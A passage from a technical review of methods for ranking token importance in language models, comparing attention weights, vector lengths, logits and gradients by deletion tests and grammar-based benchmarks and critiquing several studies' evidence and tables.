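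For coreference, the top-ranked word belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing in 61% of cases for singular proper nouns. For personal pronouns the figure was only 27%, lower than the 37% achieved by choosing the most recent pronoun. Most of the proper nouns had already appeared word for word, and this repetition raised their probability. Oh and Schuler's study can't rule out that a larger model would use pronouns' antecedents better.

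In these results, the importance of a context word depends on which word comes next. "Medical" matters for predicting "hospital" but probably not for predicting "and". A token's vector length is the same in both cases, and even attention weight times length does not depend on the word the model predicts next.

### Tests on newer models

Most of this work used BERT or other models from 2022 or earlier, but *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) adapts both the 2021 method and ALTI to models that predict the next token and use RMSNorm.

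Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested the role of length directly on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Their own score projects each contribution onto the output *o*:

*c*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ · (‖*f*(*x*ⱼ)‖ / ‖*o*ᵢ‖) · cos(*o*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ⱼ))

This score multiplies the earlier product of weight and length by a factor for direction, and the scores of all tokens and heads add up to 1. In the example with three tokens, the scores are 0, 0 and 1. A token whose vector points against the output gets a negative score.

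To test the scores, the researchers averaged each token's scores over all later positions, set the transformed vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. They left attention sinks intact because removing them does disproportionate damage. On mathematics problems and educational web pages, raw attention weights generally gave the worst ranking. Multiplying them by vector length improved the ranking, dividing by the length of the layer's output improved it slightly more, and including direction improved it the most. The order was similar when they measured Llama's accuracy on question-answering tasks. When they ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer, the results became less stable and the advantage of the full score shrank.

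They also calculated how much of the variation in the full score each factor explains in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives R² for the first token, which is an attention sink, and for all later tokens.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight and length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
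| Weight and cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length and cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For ordinary tokens, the length of the transformed vector alone explains none of the variance in the full score. The attention weight alone gives an R² of 0.449. Adding length raises this to 0.579, while adding direction instead raises it to 0.834. Because the score is defined as the product of these three factors, these figures are not independent evidence about token importance. The removal test does provide independent evidence, and it ranks the factors in the same order.

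The small role of length is consistent with *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), which reports that within a single head, the value vectors of all tokens except the sink have nearly the same length. If so, multiplying by length can hardly change the ranking of the other tokens in that head. It mainly corrects the sink's score and makes different heads comparable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average, but its share falls to 16% when Cunningham and Muça Cirone include length and to 14% when they also include direction.

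Their removal test suits scores built from attention because it blocks only what a token passes to other tokens through the attention heads. The token's hidden state still continues along the residual connection, and the word stays in the text. Deleting the word is a harder test, and a score could do well on one test and worse on the other.

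## Embedding length tested by deleting words

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar applied the harder test, removing whole words from the text, to the length of the input embedding, the simplest length in a language model. Their method, *NormXLogit*, multiplies this length by a second score, but they also report results for length alone.

### Embedding length times a logit

The second score comes from the output layer of a model fine-tuned for a task such as judging film reviews. Normally this layer reads a single final hidden state, that of the CLS marker in BERT or of the last token in Llama 2, and turns it into a logit for each label. Abbasi and colleagues apply it to the final hidden state of every token in turn and record the logit for the label that the model predicted. They call this score LogAt, for logit attribution. A token's importance is then

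score(*i*) = ‖input embedding of *i*‖ × logit of the predicted label at *i*

Suppose a model rates "a great movie with poor acting" as positive. With invented numbers, four of the words might score as follows.

| Word | Embedding length | Logit for "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.80 |
| movie | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| with | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| poor | 1.4 | −1.5 | −2.10 |

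"With" ranks above "movie" by logit alone, but multiplying the logit by embedding length reverses their order. "Poor" has a negative logit, so its long embedding lowers its score further. Length therefore amplifies both positive and negative logits.

The product also depends on the zero point of the logits, which training does not determine. Subtracting 1 from the logits of both labels leaves every probability unchanged, but "with" then scores −0.36 and "movie" −0.60, so "with" again ranks higher.

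The researchers give two reasons for including length. They cite Oyama and colleagues for the link between length and information gain, and they argue that attention adds up vectors, so longer ones should contribute more. The first reason is an extrapolation, since Oyama and colleagues tested skip-gram vectors and final hidden states, not the input embeddings of BERT or Llama. Layer normalization weakens the second, because all the models in the test normalize the embeddings before the first attention block. If length works here, it is probably because informative words have long embeddings, not because longer vectors contribute more to attention's sum.

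### AOPC

To score a ranking, the researchers remove the top-ranked *K*% of tokens from each text and measure how far the probability of the originally predicted label *ŷ* falls:

AOPC(*K*) = average over texts of [*p*(*ŷ* | full text) − *p*(*ŷ* | text without its top *K*%)]

They then average over values of *K* up to 90%. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", the name used in an earlier draft of *NormXLogit*. The published version calls the same quantity the comprehensiveness confidence drop.

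For example, a model might rate a review as positive with a probability of 0.95. If one ranking puts the decisive word first, the probability is 0.60 after one deletion, 0.50 after two and 0.55 after three. The drops from 0.95 are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.40, which average to an AOPC of 0.40. If another ranking picks the same three words but puts the decisive one last, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.55, and the AOPC is only 0.18.

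For BERT and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the researchers remove a token by replacing it with the mask marker. Llama 2 has no such marker, so they delete the token instead. Removing words at random also lowers confidence, often by a lot, so an AOPC means little without the AOPC for a random order to compare it with.

### Gradient-based rivals

The main comparisons are with three attribution methods that use gradients. The simplest, Gradient Norm, measures the size of the output's gradient with respect to a token's embedding. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, define it with the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, usually as a dot product.

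For the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.5, −1), Gradient Norm gives 1.5. The dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, but Abbasi and colleagues' version of Gradient×Input adds up the absolute values of the products, which gives 2. Doubling the embedding's length without changing the gradient would leave Gradient Norm at 1.5 but raise their Gradient×Input score to 4, so this competing score already depends partly on embedding length.

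Both methods use the gradient at a single point, which can mislead. Suppose an output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, so both methods give a score of 0, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over small steps from 0 to 2, which gives about 0.5, then multiplies by the distance, 2, for a score of about 1.

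The gradient methods have two handicaps in this comparison. First, taking absolute values discards the sign, so a word that lowers the score of the predicted label can rank at the top, and removing it makes the model more confident. NormXLogit keeps the sign, but embedding length has no sign either. Second, the researchers cut Integrated Gradients from 50 steps to 25 for Llama 2 to save computation. Neither handicap makes length look better than it should compared with a random order.

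NormXLogit took 0.36 seconds on a 512-token input to BERT, compared with 1.79 seconds for Integrated Gradients and 2.36 for DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through every layer. Computing embedding length alone doesn't require running the model.

### Length on its own

The classification tasks are SST-2 (sentiment), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). The table gives the average AOPC, where higher is better.

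| Task | Model | Random order | Length | Integrated Gradients | Output-layer logit | Logit × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Llama 2 | 0.256 | 0.299 | 0.220 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| SST-2 | DeBERTa | 0.266 | 0.360 | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.386 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.245 | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.364 | 0.423 |
| MNLI | Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| MNLI | DeBERTa | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.571 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
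| MNLI | BERT | 0.361 | 0.393 | 0.466 | 0.566 | 0.556 |
| QNLI | Llama 2 | 0.284 | 0.272 | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.363 |
| QNLI | DeBERTa | 0.306 | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.435 | 0.474 |
| QNLI | BERT | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.394 | 0.402 |

Ordering words by embedding length beats a random order in ten of twelve cases, which are seven of these nine rows and all three models on a fourth task, STS-B. The exceptions are Llama 2 on MNLI, where the difference of 0.001 is effectively a tie, and Llama 2 on QNLI. The published results give no margins of error. Measuring the model's accuracy after removal instead of its confidence gives the same two exceptions, but with a larger gap on MNLI. Accuracy there stayed at 0.497 when words were removed by length and fell to 0.466 when they were removed in a random order.

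So length carries only a weak signal. Averaged over the nine rows, length improves on a random order by 0.035, Integrated Gradients by 0.071, and the output-layer logit by 0.118. DecompX, which the researchers could run only on BERT, scores 0.574 on SST-2, 0.585 on MNLI and 0.460 on QNLI. On a scale where a random order is 0% and DecompX is 100%, length reaches 14% to 20% in BERT and Integrated Gradients reaches 37% to 49%.

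On SST-2 with Llama 2, embedding length beats all three gradient methods, but so does deleting words in random order. The result therefore reflects how poorly the gradient methods do in this set-up more than how well length does.

Embedding length also depends on the task only through fine-tuning. A word's input embedding is otherwise the same in every text, so the embedding of "not" is equally long in a review where it reverses the verdict and in one where it doesn't matter. This may be why length does better on sentiment than on the two sentence-pair tasks, where the answer depends on how words in one sentence relate to words in the other.

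Multiplying the output-layer logit by embedding length helps in eight of the twelve cases, makes no difference in one and hurts in three. In the nine classification cases, the average gain is 0.012, and more than half of the total gain comes from SST-2 with BERT. Most of NormXLogit's success in classification therefore comes from the output layer.

### Rare words at the end of similar sentences

The fourth task, STS-B, is to rate how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5. There is no predicted label, so the researchers measure the Pearson correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings. This correlation should be low after they remove the top-ranked tokens, and high in the opposite test, where they keep only those tokens.

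| Ranking | Removed: Llama 2 | Removed: DeBERTa | Removed: BERT | Kept: Llama 2 | Kept: DeBERTa | Kept: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.283 | 0.430 | 0.457 | 0.347 | 0.430 | 0.428 |
| Length | 0.251 | 0.199 | 0.321 | 0.658 | 0.714 | 0.599 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.358 | 0.394 | 0.677 | 0.637 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.237 | 0.227 | 0.370 | 0.330 | 0.669 | 0.643 |
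| Output-layer logit | 0.167 | 0.423 | 0.313 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
| Logit × length | 0.233 | 0.320 | 0.281 | 0.235 | 0.538 | 0.582 |

These are embedding length's best results in the study. With DeBERTa, embedding length beats every other method in both tests, and with Llama 2 it leads by a wide margin when only the top tokens are kept. In BERT, removing the tokens with the longest embeddings does more damage than removing DecompX's top tokens (0.336).

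Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the dataset. The sentences in a pair are short and often begin alike, and the difference that decides the rating tends to be a less frequent word near the end. Such words have long embeddings. In a pair like "a man is playing a guitar" and "a man is playing a flute", removing "guitar" and "flute" would leave two identical sentences.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. If rarity is what matters, ranking words by rarity should work about as well as ranking them by length, but the study has no such baseline. It also has no baseline for position, which would show how much of the result comes from words being near the end. Without these, the results show that length finds the deciding words in STS-B, but not that it adds anything beyond word frequency.

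For a rating, the output-layer score is the distance between the output at a token and the model's actual answer. As the formula is written, the tokens whose outputs are furthest from the answer score highest. This seems inconsistent with the argument for classification, that important tokens resemble CLS. It might explain why the score does so badly when Llama 2 keeps only the top-scoring tokens.

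### Finding the word that decides the grammar

A separate test uses BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one word, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. In "The sister of doctors writes", the noun "sister" requires "writes" rather than "write". BLiMP is useful for attribution because grammar determines which word should matter, so it can be identified without deleting anything. Abbasi and colleagues call that word the evidence.

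They reused five kinds of sentence from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, covering agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to. They masked the word that has to agree, had RoBERTa fill it in, and checked how highly each method ranked the evidence for the correct form.

The main measure is average precision. When there is only one evidence word, it is 1 divided by that word's rank. In the paper's example, "Karla thinks about it", the evidence word is "Karla". A method that scores "about" highest and "Karla" second highest has an average precision of 0.5.

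Ranking by embedding length gives an average precision of 0.35. The researchers call this a high alignment, which they take to confirm that embedding lengths are informative. Whether it is high depends on what chance would give. If one evidence word lands at a random place among *n* tokens, the expected average precision is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

which is 0.37 for seven tokens, 0.34 for eight and 0.31 for nine. The five example sentences in the paper come to seven or eight tokens each, counting the full stop and RoBERTa's two boundary markers and assuming one token per word. Length therefore does about as well as shuffling the tokens. If the ranking leaves out the boundary markers, chance rises to between 0.41 and 0.46 and length falls below it.

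The study's random baseline is a poor guide here because it gives every token an equal score, and the average precision then depends on how the software treats ties. For eight tokens, breaking the ties at random gives 0.34, while counting all eight as found at the same moment gives 1/8, or 0.125. A score of 0.35 would look impressive against the second baseline, although it is barely better than random ordering.

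Yin and Neubig, whose evidence test Abbasi and colleagues adapted, tested random scores as a baseline for GPT-2. On the same five kinds of sentence, the random scores achieved between 0.41 and 0.85 on a closely related measure. These figures show how high chance results can be in short sentences, but they are not a baseline for RoBERTa, because GPT-2 uses only the words before the one it predicts and so had shorter inputs.

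The second measure, the share of the total score that goes to the evidence, supports the same conclusion. Embedding length gets 0.14, while spreading the score evenly over seven or eight tokens would give 0.14 or 0.125. However, if embedding lengths vary little from word to word, this measure could hardly have given a different result.

A near-chance result makes sense for these sentences. Embedding length may well separate "sister" from "the" and "of", but not from "doctors", and a proper name elsewhere in the sentence could easily have a longer embedding than the subject. The best result in the test, an average precision of 0.50 at layer 7, came from using the output layer to score each token by its logit for the word "plural". This is probably because all five kinds of sentence depend on the difference between singular and plural.

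### Weaknesses of deletion tests

Deleting words leaves fragments of text, which alone can lower a model's confidence. The usual reply is that deleting words in random order leaves fragments too, so comparing against a random order controls for this effect.

That reply only partly works, since the kind of damage depends on the ranking. Removing the tokens with the longest embeddings should leave mostly function words, while removing tokens at random leaves the usual mixture. Keeping only the tokens with the longest embeddings should leave mostly content words. For Llama 2 on MNLI, removing the top tokens by length is no better than removing random ones. But when only the top tokens remain, the confidence drop is 0.315, the smallest of any method, compared with 0.404 for a random order and 0.442 for Integrated Gradients. For BERT on MNLI and DeBERTa on QNLI, length is better than a random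 order at choosing which tokens to remove but worse at choosing which to keep.

NormXLogit does worse in the second test than in the first. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that it finds words that matter through their context, so the prediction needs these words but also needs the rest of the text. That could be right, but the change in the kind of fragment could also explain the difference.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* further objects that removing an input token also changes the queries and keys of the other tokens. This shifts the attention pattern, so the experimenter is studying a different computation. Value Zeroing avoids this by leaving the attention weights unchanged. The objection matters when tracing how information flows through a layer. But a test of whether the answer depends on a word should include the shift in attention, because that shift is part of the word's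 effect.

Another limitation is that raw AOPC values are meaningful mainly when compared within one model and task. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, describe faithfulness metrics of this kind as misleading and propose a normalized version. In the results above, deleting words in random order scores 0.421 for Llama 2 on MNLI, which is higher than the score for deleting them by embedding length with any model on SST-2 or QNLI. This does not mean that a random order is better at identifying important words.

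Deleting one word at a time also understates the importance of redundant words, as in Abbasi and colleagues' example "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." Suppose the probability of a negative rating is 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.93 without "mediocre", 0.92 without "bad" and 0.30 without both. Deleted separately, the words score only 0.02 and 0.03, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.65.

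AOPC handles this better than single deletions because it removes the top-ranked words together. A ranking that puts both words at the top gets the full score, while one that puts "mediocre" first and "bad" near the end gets a much lower one. An attribution method that removes one token at a time, such as Value Zeroing, is liable to miss both words.

### When attribution methods disagree

Established attribution methods often contradict one another, which weakens the case for checking length against one of them instead of deleting words. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* notes that even variants of gradient-based scores disagree considerably, and that this undermines the common practice of using them as a standard. The table shows the large differences between methods in Yin and Neubig's results for GPT-2. It gives the mean reciprocal rank of the evidence word, the average of 1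 divided by its rank.

| Method | Pronoun matches gender of noun | Noun matches determiner |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.718 | 0.449 |
| Gradient Norm | 0.478 | 0.598 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.468 | 0.983 |
| Erasing one token | 0.764 | 0.604 |

Gradient×Input scores nearly perfectly on determiners (0.983) and worse than chance on pronouns. Yin and Neubig observe that it often gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, and in these sentences the determiner comes directly before the noun being predicted. The high score therefore probably reflects position more than grammar. The success of embedding length on STS-B could be a similar coincidence.

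To address this, they score each word by how much it favours the right answer over one specific wrong answer, such as "himself" instead of "herself". With this change, erasing one token reaches 0.964 on pronouns. Gradient×Input falls to 0.603 on determiners, which fits the suspicion about position. This change isn't reliable everywhere, since erasure scored this way drops to 0.363 on determiners, below random scores. The remedy can't be applied to embedding length, which is the same whichever two answers are compared.

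*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* recommends tasks like BLiMP, where grammar determines in advance which word should matter. This avoids both damaged text and a disputed standard of importance. It assumes that the model uses the word that grammar requires. BERT's 99% accuracy after fine-tuning makes that likely, but a model could sometimes reach the right answer in another way. When the researchers replaced one token at a time with a marker for unknown words, Value Zeroing agreed best with the resulting drops in probability, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.31.

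Value Zeroing did poorly, however, when Abbasi and colleagues tested it on SST-2 with BERT. They concluded that it is not faithful to the model's decisions, and they blame redundant words and the way its scores combine across layers. How well a method performs can evidently depend on the task and on whether the experimenter removes tokens one at a time or together.

Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that lets users choose among gradients, Integrated Gradients and blocking out single tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, still ranks attribution methods by deletion scores, together with insertion scores, which measure how well the answer recovers as the top-ranked parts return. On one set of visual puzzles, the best method depends on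 the score. Attention rollout is slightly ahead on insertion, 0.622 to 0.617, and the paper's own method, VTRACE, is ahead on deletion, 0.239 to 0.270, where lower is better.

Small differences between methods in the deletion results therefore deserve little weight. Embedding length has a large advantage on STS-B, in all three models and in both the removal and the keep-only test, but its advantage on the other tasks is small and does not appear consistently across the two tests.

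### Deleting words from a sum of vectors

Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, avoid the extra model runs that deletion requires by leaving the model out. They represent a prompt by the sum *E* of its words' GloVe vectors, which have 50 entries each, and subtract one word's vector *e* at a time. Two of their three scores measure how far the sum turns and how much its length changes:

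turn = (1 − cos(*E*, *E* − *e*)) / 2, length change = | ‖*E*‖ − ‖*E* − *e*‖ | / ‖*E*‖

If a prompt has two words with the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4), their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. Without the second word the length is 3, so the length change is 0.4 and the turn is 0.2. The third score sums the absolute values of the entries in the word's vector, giving extra weight to entries whose sign is opposite to that of the corresponding entry in the prompt's vector. The word's importance is the product of the three scores.

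VISTA uses the length of vectors built from GloVe embeddings, not of vectors inside a language model. Its scores would be identical for GPT-2 and Llama, so they can't show how either model processes the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues list some of the method's limits, including that GloVe ignores context and that the sum ignores how words interact.

The paper's only evidence is one worked example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", in which "AI" ranks first with a score of 10.60 and "The" ranks last with 0.0018. It does not test deletions on a model or compare the method with another. The scores in the example cannot come from real vectors. Five of the seven words have a turn score above 0.5, which means that removing any one of them would turn the sum of the word vectors by more than 90 degrees. This requires each of the five vectors to extend further in the prompt's direction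 than the prompt's own vector does. The other two words' scores imply that they also point partly in that direction, so the seven vectors would together extend more than five times as far as the prompt's vector, even though they must add up to exactly that vector.

An optional step trains a statistical model to predict the rank VISTA gives each word, so the model can't serve as a check either.

Ahmed and colleagues recognize that "not" is a hard case, since it may barely change the direction or length of the sum, and they rely on the third score to give it proper weight. But because they multiply the three scores, two low scores lower the result whatever the third is.

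## Hidden-state length, word class and syntax

The length of a hidden state, unlike that of an input embedding, can change with context. Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, rank the tokens of a sentence by the length of their hidden states at layer 8 of BERT-base. They conclude that content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, rank above function words and punctuation. They present this measure as an alternative to attention weights, which are often high for punctuation.

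### Ranking tokens at layer 8 of BERT

The method runs the model once per sentence. For every token, including the markers CLS and SEP, it computes the L2 norm of the 768-entry vector at layer 8, which Ghosh and colleagues call activation strength. They chose layer 8 because earlier work on BERT had associated the lower layers with word forms, the middle layers with grammar and the upper layers with meaning, and they regard layer 8 as the transition from grammar to meaning.

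A token is then HIGH if its hidden-state length exceeds τ, the 75th percentile of the lengths in its sentence, and LOW otherwise.

A second measure, the activation shift, compares two similar sentences token by token:

Δᵢ = ‖*h*ᵢ(sentence A) − *h*ᵢ(sentence B)‖

The researchers add up the shifts of the HIGH tokens and divide by the total shift. They interpret a result far above 0.5 as meaning that HIGH tokens dominate the change in meaning.

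They applied the method to 732 sentences that express sentiment. For this corpus they report only a general trend, that content words often rank highest, and give three word pieces as examples: "fold" from "unfolds", "no" from "connoisseur" and "ant" from "nonchalant". These examples are ambiguous because BERT splits words missing from its vocabulary, so word pieces come mostly from rare words, and "no" and "ant" have little to do with the meaning of the full words.

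The paper's only evidence is a few example sentences. It does not report how many HIGH tokens are content words, control for word frequency or include a deletion test.

### Two tables for one sentence

Ghosh and colleagues give two sets of layer 8 lengths for "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", the second alongside lengths for layer 9.

| Token | Layer 8, first table | Layer 8, second table | Layer 9 |
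|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 19.66 | 18.87 | 17.31 |
| who | 21.00 | 19.80 | 19.43 |
| is | 20.81 | 19.78 | 18.72 |
| the | 20.36 | 19.93 | 19.10 |
| prime | 21.98 | 20.42 | 18.47 |
| minister | 21.41 | 20.36 | 19.08 |
| of | 21.38 | 20.89 | 18.65 |
| Canada | 21.40 | 21.40 | 19.99 |
| ? | 10.91 | 19.85 | 19.99 |
| SEP | 9.59 | 9.57 | 7.61 |

In the first table, the three content words have the longest vectors, but the vector for "Canada" is only 0.02, or about 0.1%, longer than the one for "of". In the second, the vector for "of" is longer than those for both "prime" and "minister". Under the paper's threshold, that makes "of" HIGH and "minister" LOW.

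The two layer 8 columns should be identical, because in evaluation mode BERT always gives the same output for the same sentence, but only "Canada" matches. The question mark has a length of 10.9 in one table and 19.8 in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The columns might come from different layers or slightly different inputs. A copying error is also possible, since the question mark's first value, 10.9093, is almost exactly the length of SEP (10.9091) in the table for another sentence.

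That other sentence is "Who is the president of France?" Its longest vectors are those for "president" (21.08), the question mark (21.05), "France" (20.99) and "who" (20.97). The threshold classifies the question mark as HIGH and "France" as LOW. Ghosh and colleagues call the question mark "the pivotal element of inquiry", although they criticize attention weights for highlighting punctuation.

Leaving out markers and punctuation gives a fairer test of the claim about word class. Comparing every content word with every function word gives an AUROC of 1.0 for the France question, and 1.0 and 0.83 for the two versions of the Canada question. So content words mostly have longer vectors in these examples, but the two questions are nearly identical. At layer 9, the AUROC for the Canada question is 0.5, no better than guessing.

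Every token except the question mark has a longer vector at layer 8 than at layer 9, and "of" loses the most length between the two (2.24). This weakens the researchers' interpretation that layer 8 captures meaning and layer 9 structure, which they base on the content words having longer vectors at layer 8. They also describe CLS as having a consistently high activation strength, but its vector is shorter than that of every word in all of these measurements.

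### Why most lengths fall between 20 and 22

BERT normalizes each hidden state at the end of a layer. If all the gains equaled *c* and there were no bias, every vector would have length *c*√768, or about 27.7*c*. A gain of about 0.76 would give a length of 21. This is why most lengths in the first table and the France table fall between 20 and 22, regardless of what the words mean.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira derive a similar result for unequal gains. If the entries of the normalized vectors all follow the same distribution, a token's squared length, averaged over many contexts, approaches

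‖γ‖² + ‖β‖²

where γ and β are the layer's gains and biases. This number is a constant of the layer and doesn't depend on the token. They note that the assumption doesn't necessarily hold in practice. With unequal gains, length still varies somewhat with direction. SEP, at about half the usual length, is an extreme case: its normalized vector must lie mostly in entries with small gains, or the bias must partly cancel it.

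Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold at the upper quartile because, they say, a few tokens typically have disproportionately large activations. In their tables, however, most tokens have similarly large activations and one or two have much smaller ones. A quartile threshold also labels about a quarter of the tokens HIGH even if all the hidden-state lengths are within 1% of each other.

### Changing two words in a sentence

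To test the activation shift, Ghosh and colleagues compared "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" with "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!"

| Token | Shift | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| day / walk | 17.83 | 24% |
| park / beach | 15.83 | 22% |
| at | 8.88 | 12% |
| the | 7.98 | 11% |
| beautiful | 7.11 | 10% |
| a | 6.62 | 9% |
| enjoying | 4.21 | 6% |
| !, CLS and SEP together | 5.12 | 7% |

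The two replaced words account for 46% of the total change. They shifted the most because the measure compares the vectors of two different words at those positions. Among the unchanged words, "at" and "the" shifted more than "beautiful" and "enjoying". Ghosh and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the new context's effect on neighbouring words, but the result doesn't support the claim that content words dominate the change.

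The shift mostly measures change in direction. If both versions of a token have length 21, a shift of 17.83 means the vector turned about 50 degrees, and a shift of 8.88 means it turned about 24 degrees. The paper doesn't list lengths for this pair of sentences, so readers can't tell which tokens were HIGH.

The paper's main figure for dominance, 76%, comes from a different example, which starts with "Suppose". In it, "president" and "Canada" account for 11.2 and 9.7 of the total shift of 27.5. The lengths that put these two words in the HIGH group also look more like an illustration than a measurement. "Of" has a length of 17.6 in this example, compared with 20.9 to 21.4 in the tables for the two similar questions, and the content words are longer than the function words by more than 3, compared with less than 1 in the tables. Ghosh and colleagues say that HIGH tokens make up about 25% of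 the tokens in the example, but two of the six tokens are HIGH, which is 33%.

Ghosh and colleagues also put different instructions, such as "Summarize" and "Translate to French", in front of the same sentence and measured the shifts. In one comparison, the largest shift was at "sum", the first piece of "Summarize", where the two inputs again contain different words. They hope that such shifts can explain why some prompts lead to better answers. But BERT isn't trained to follow instructions, and the experiment includes no answers to compare.

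### Word class over many contexts

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's averages over many occurrences provide a somewhat broader check of the claim about content words. Eight of their 34 example tokens at BERT's sixth layer are mainly function words or common adverbs: "his", "had", "your", "because", "just", "off", "though" and "once".

The eight tokens have a typical length of 21.7 and the other 26 have a typical length of 22.1, with an AUROC of 0.71 between the two groups. Content words tend to have longer vectors at this layer too, but the typical lengths differ by less than 2%, and "once" and "off" have longer vectors than "hunter" and "achieved". The sample is small, and its function words are also its most frequent words, so the effect of word class can't be separated from that of frequency.

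Separating the two is difficult because studies disagree about how frequency relates to vector length. In *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) averaged each word's vectors from the last layer of BERT-base. The length of the average correlated with the word's log frequency at 0.17 for stopwords and 0.38 for about a million other words. More frequent words thus tended to have longer average vectors, the reverse of what Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found throughout the model.

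One difference is that Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues studied whole words, while Yamagiwa and Shimodaira studied tokens. Most words in a set of a million consist of several tokens, and averaging the tokens' vectors tends to produce a shorter one. Rare words have the most tokens, so they would have the shortest vectors. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira demonstrate this effect but find that it fades in deeper layers, so it may not explain the whole disagreement.

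In newer models that don't normalize the hidden state after each layer, some function words have long vectors. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, studied models such as Qwen3 while they reasoned through problems. Words that organize an argument, such as "if" and "but", stood out more by vector length in layer 30 (late) than in layer 20 (middle). The evidence is a visualization of examples rather than a count, but it is another reason not to treat long vectors as a general sign of content words.

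### Choosing words to replace in translation training

An earlier study, *Importance-Aware Data Augmentation for Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested hidden-state length by its effect on translation. The researchers trained models to translate English into German with up to three preceding sentences as context. Such models often make little use of the context, so the researchers replaced some words at random during training, favoring important words in the current sentence and unimportant words in the context. The model then had to recover the missing information from the surrounding sentences.

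In their example, the context is about a grandmother whose legs have stopped working, and the current sentence is "Today, she had another attack." Replacing "she" forces the model to look back to "grandmother".

They compared two measures of importance. The first is the length of a token's hidden state in the top layer, which they motivated by citing Schakel and Wilson's work on word vectors. Unlike Ghosh and colleagues, they measured it before the layer's normalization step, so the lengths can vary freely. The second is the length of the gradient of the training loss with respect to the token's embedding, which also takes the correct translation into account. It takes more computation because it requires a backward pass as well as a forward one.

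The scores then adjust a base replacement probability of 10%. For a token with score φ, in a document where the scores have mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the probability is

*p* = sigmoid(logit(0.1) ± 0.1 × (φ − μ)/*s*)

with a plus sign in the current sentence and a minus sign in the context. The table gives results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, on collections of talks (TED), news commentary and European Parliament debates.

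| Training text | TED | News | Europarl |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 24.3 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Words replaced at a fixed rate | 24.6 | 24.9 | 31.9 |
| Words chosen by hidden-state length | 26.1 | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Words chosen by gradient length | 26.2 | 26.4 | 33.0 |

The gradient does better on all three collections, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. In a version that masks words instead of replacing them, it leads by 0.1 to 0.5 points. The gap is larger in a separate test, in which the model had to choose the right German pronoun for "it". Accuracy was 68.0% with a fixed replacement rate, 71.2% with hidden-state length and 73.8% with the gradient.

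Hidden-state length therefore gives most of the benefit of the gradient with less computation. It is less certain that the method works by finding important words. Replacing the lengths with random scores gave only 24.6 BLEU on TED, which suggests that the lengths contain useful information. But when the researchers reversed the rule, so that training replaced short-vector words in the current sentence and long-vector words in the context, the result was still 25.7. The reversed rule thus kept 1.1 of the 1.5 points that the original rule gained over random scores. With BLEU computed over whole documents, it kept 0.5 of 1.3 points.

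The gain is also surprisingly large, given how little the scores change the replacement probabilities. A token whose length is one standard deviation above the mean has a replacement probability of 10.9% in the current sentence and 9.1% in the context, instead of 10%. The published tables omit the spread across repeated training runs, which would help show how much of the gain is due to chance.

Wu and colleagues also checked which parts of speech their method replaced. It replaced more words from the major word classes in the current sentence and fewer in the context, as they intended. They checked only the gradient version, so their study contains no evidence about the word class of tokens with long hidden states.

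### Directions with short or long vectors

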